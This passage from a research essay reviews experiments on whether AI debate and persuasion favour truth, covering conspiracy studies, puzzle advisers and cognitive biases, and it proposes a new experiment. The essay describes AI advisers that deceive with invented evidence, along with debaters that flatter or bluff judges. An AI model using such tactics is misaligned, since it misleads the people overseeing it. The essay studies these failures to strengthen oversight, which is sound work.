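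Even this calculation depends on who is open to persuasion. Suppose that 40.4% of people know the answer to a typical question and can't be persuaded otherwise, while the rest guess and are right half the time. This gives the 70.2% accuracy of the people who took the quiz alone, with 29.8% guessing right and 29.8% guessing wrong. On that assumption, Claude's truthful arguments corrected 41% of the wrong guesses, and its deceptive arguments turned 51% of the right guesses wrong. If instead everyone who was right had been equally open to persuasion, the deceptive arguments would have changed only 22% of their minds, compared with 41% for the truthful arguments, and truth would have the advantage.

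In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues on COVID-19 claims, a consultant arguing for the truth won over 74.7% of judges who began with the wrong answer, while one arguing for a falsehood won over only 50.7% of judges who began with the right answer. Here too, the gap may come from what the judges already knew rather than from an advantage for truth. People who start out right probably know more about the subject, which would make them harder to persuade even if the arguments on both sides were equally good.

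### The effect of being confident

Liu and colleagues recommended repeating their experiment with harder questions, on which people are right only about half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used such questions. Participants answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Those in the first experiment got 49% right. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser and answered those again.

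In the first two experiments, the last discussion was about a puzzle the participant had been very unsure of, and the AI adviser always argued against their answer. In the first experiment, the adviser changed people's minds 76% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 82% of the time when it argued for a false one. The difference could be due to chance, and the second experiment found no advantage for truth either.

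Jones and colleagues then combined data from all four of their experiments, including discussions of puzzles people had felt sure about. They estimated that truth has an advantage of about one percentage point when the listener is 50% confident, and about 17 points when the listener is 90% confident. Most of the increase came from people who were right: the estimated chance that the AI would change their minds fell from 82% to 60% as their confidence rose from 50% to 90%. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

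This helps explain the results of Costello and colleagues. On the scale that Jones and colleagues used, 0% confidence means guessing and 100% means certainty. Someone who rates a conspiracy theory at 75 out of 100 is halfway between the two, at about 50% confidence. Everyone in the conspiracy studies was at or below that level, where Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for truth.

Truth's advantage also seems to require a conversation. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no argument. These messages changed people's minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% of the time when they were false. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. People who can question an adviser may therefore notice some weak arguments even without an opposing debater.

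Some false answers were hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the question is when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine, and AI advisers who had to argue for day five gave up more than half the time. Across all the puzzles, advisers abandoned a false position in 8.0% of conversations, but abandoned a true one in only one of 1,467 conversations.

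In the last experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which never gave up in 702 conversations. They had also removed some puzzles on which the earlier model often gave up, including the sourdough one, but the change of model probably explains part of the drop in giving up. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. The persuasion version may therefore describe conversations between people better than conversations with a capable AI.

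Even where truth has an advantage, the cause is uncertain. An AI usually believes the true answer to these puzzles, and Carro and colleagues found in a 2025 experiment that AI debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. An AI that believes a false answer might have the same advantage when defending it.

The low-confidence results matter most for supervising AI, because supervisors need help with questions they can't answer themselves. High confidence isn't a reliable safeguard either. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers to the puzzles, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

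Judges may also struggle to learn which advisers to distrust. In the second experiment, participants never found out whether the adviser had been right. An adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row still changed people's minds on the last puzzle 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had given four right answers. When participants in the first experiment did learn the correct answers, the unreliable adviser still changed their minds 61% of the time. Developers plan to use debate on questions where nobody can tell judges the correct answers.

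### Which versions these experiments test

All these conversations directly test the persuasion version of the premise. Together, they count against it as a general rule, at least when capable AI systems talk to people who are unsure. They don't rule out that truth is sometimes more persuasive, since it did better with confident listeners and when the speaker had to be truthful.

As the examples comparing the four versions showed, we can't infer from this result whether the others hold. The table shows what each experiment tests, with two experiments from earlier sections for comparison.

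| Experiment | Persuasion | Refutation | Equilibrium | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conversations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Costello and colleagues, corrections | No | Partly | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, quizzes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jones and colleagues, puzzles | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy and debate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026), debate training | No | Partly | No | Yes |

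None of the persuasion experiments tested the equilibrium version, because none searched for the most successful lie. Costello and colleagues, for example, used the same general instructions in every conversation and let the model improvise. The experiments didn't test the training version either, because the persuaders weren't trained on the listeners' decisions. The first conspiracy study used a specially trained model, but the training had made it more likely to follow instructions, not more persuasive.

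The conversations do provide some evidence about single-step verifiability, since people accepted facts the AI had invented. In the first conspiracy study, a typical case for a theory contained about a dozen checkable claims, of which about three were false. But nobody asked participants to examine any particular claim, and a person who misses a false claim among a dozen might still recognise it when an opponent points to it.

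Other invented facts would remain a problem even then. If the AI cites a government document that doesn't exist, someone without access to the archives can't tell by examining the claim. In a debate about conspiracy theories, the judge would need something like the verified quotations in the reading experiments, such as a reliable search of the original sources.

### Correcting a lie afterwards

The final stage of the conspiracy studies by Costello and colleagues comes closest to testing refutation. Every participant who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory learned that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to nearly six points below its level before the first conversation.

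One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident. The second chatbot then explained, among other things, that the trails people see in the sky are contrails, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

These corrections show that people can recognise the flaws in a false case once someone explains them. But refutation was easier here than it would be in a debate. The second chatbot spoke last, so the first couldn't defend its claims or invent new ones. Participants also already knew that the first AI might have deceived them, which a judge in a debate would have to work out. And because they didn't rate the theory again between the warning and the rebuttal, we can't tell how much of the fall in their ratings came from the warning alone.

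The second chatbot could also read the first one's instructions, so it knew that the first had orders to promote the theory and permission to make things up. An honest debater sees only what its opponent says and has to find the flaw without that help.

Even so, the fourth study is somewhat encouraging. Its corrections reversed the effect of the pro-conspiracy arguments, even though they came from GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than the four that had made those arguments. GPT-4o did have the last word, though, and the audience was given a warning.

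However, the studies don't show whether a liar could do the same to an honest speaker. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against a theory also talked to the second chatbot, and their belief stayed low. But that chatbot was instructed to rebut false claims, so it had little reason to attack a mostly accurate case. A fair test would let a dishonest chatbot, with the same freedom to invent evidence, reply to an honest one. If dishonest replies also moved belief by 19 points, the last speaker would win and truth would have no advantage.

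### What unopposed persuasion reveals about judges

These experiments arguably provide very little evidence about debate because they leave out the opponent. For example, Rahman and colleagues found that truth had no overall advantage with a single consultant, which gave little indication that debate would make judges more accurate.

Another reading is that the conversations reveal weaknesses that a trained debater could exploit. Jones and colleagues found that when an AI adviser opened with flattery, the odds that it would change the person's mind were about two and a half times as high, even after they controlled for features of the person's first message. They stress that this doesn't prove flattery caused the difference. But if it did, a debater rewarded for winning could learn to flatter the judge, and its opponent would have no false statement to refute.

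Another possible weakness is that a confident tone may sway judges. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than the human persuaders did, and that people who read more of these words followed the persuader more often. An opponent can point out that a claim is less certain than it sounds, but this only helps if the judge then gives less weight to the tone.

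Adding an opponent doesn't necessarily remove this kind of error. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used jargon, faulty logic, extra length or repeated appeals to an earlier point. These techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. But the other side's speeches stayed the same as in the original debate, so it couldn't respond to the technique. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, which probably makes the average larger than it would be for a random selection.

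The first reading is right that experiments with an unopposed persuader can't show whether debate works. The second is more useful for predicting how debate could fail, especially after training. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to bluff in training, as one would expect if judges respond to confidence as well as evidence. If honest and dishonest cases are equally persuasive at first, any advantage for honesty has to come from the replies, and a judge who is easily swayed by style will benefit less from them.

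### An experiment that would connect the two

Researchers could test both readings by giving the same claims to the same kinds of judges, with and without an opponent. Two experiments already do much of this. Rahman and colleagues made the comparison using COVID-19 claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made a similar one using unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy barely changed with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%).

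The judges in those debates started below 50% accuracy, so even changing their answers at random would have raised it somewhat. The main gap in both experiments is that the researchers instructed the debaters to argue but didn't optimise them to win. Jones and colleagues also suggest testing a debate format with their factual questions, on which a single AI was so persuasive.

A fuller experiment would start with claims that people judge correctly about half the time. It would record each judge's confidence before the argument, so that the researchers could separate the argument's effect from that of prior knowledge.

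The claims should include conspiracies that really happened. In the studies by Costello and colleagues, the honest side almost always argued against a conspiracy, so any advantage for truth would be hard to distinguish from an advantage for debunking. Someone who denied a real conspiracy would be arguing for a falsehood while sounding like a debunker. Liu and colleagues' follow-up quiz included some suitable true conspiracies, such as tobacco companies burying evidence that smoking is deadly and the CIA testing LSD on people without their knowledge.

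The researchers would then randomly assign each judge to one of these formats:

1. One AI argues for the truth.
2. One AI argues for the falsehood.
3. One AI argues for the answer it believes.
4. Two AIs argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments.
5. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and reply to each other.

A control group would answer without any help. The first two formats test the persuasion version. The third is a baseline that Elasky and colleagues consider cleaner than a consultant with an assigned answer. Comparing the fourth format with the fifth would show how much the replies add beyond hearing a case for each answer. In the fifth, the true and false sides should speak last equally often and have the same freedom to invent evidence.

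Suppose 50% of judges are right without help, 70% are right after hearing only the case for the true answer, and 30% are right after hearing only the case for the false one. If 50% are right after a debate, the two cases have just cancelled each other out. If 65% are right, and that is more than in the fourth format, the replies have favoured the truth, as the refutation version predicts.

Each format would need an ordinary version and an optimised one. Researchers could optimise the AIs by training them against an AI judge. Generating many arguments and keeping the most persuasive, as Khan and colleagues did, would take less computing. The single advisers would have to be optimised as much as the debaters, or a difference between the formats might only reflect a difference in skill. The final judges would be people who had played no part in the optimisation, because an AI may learn tricks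 that work on an AI judge but not on people.

If judges' accuracy after debates rose from 65% to 75% after the debaters were optimised, training would have made debate more useful. If it fell to 45%, the debaters would probably have found mistakes judges make that an opponent couldn't correct. The transcripts could show whether the honest debater missed the flaw in the other side's argument or pointed it out without convincing the judge.

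The experiment would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 385 judges in each group, each giving one verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. Testing five formats with two kinds of AI, plus the control group, would take about 4,200 people, slightly more than Costello and colleagues recruited. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many.
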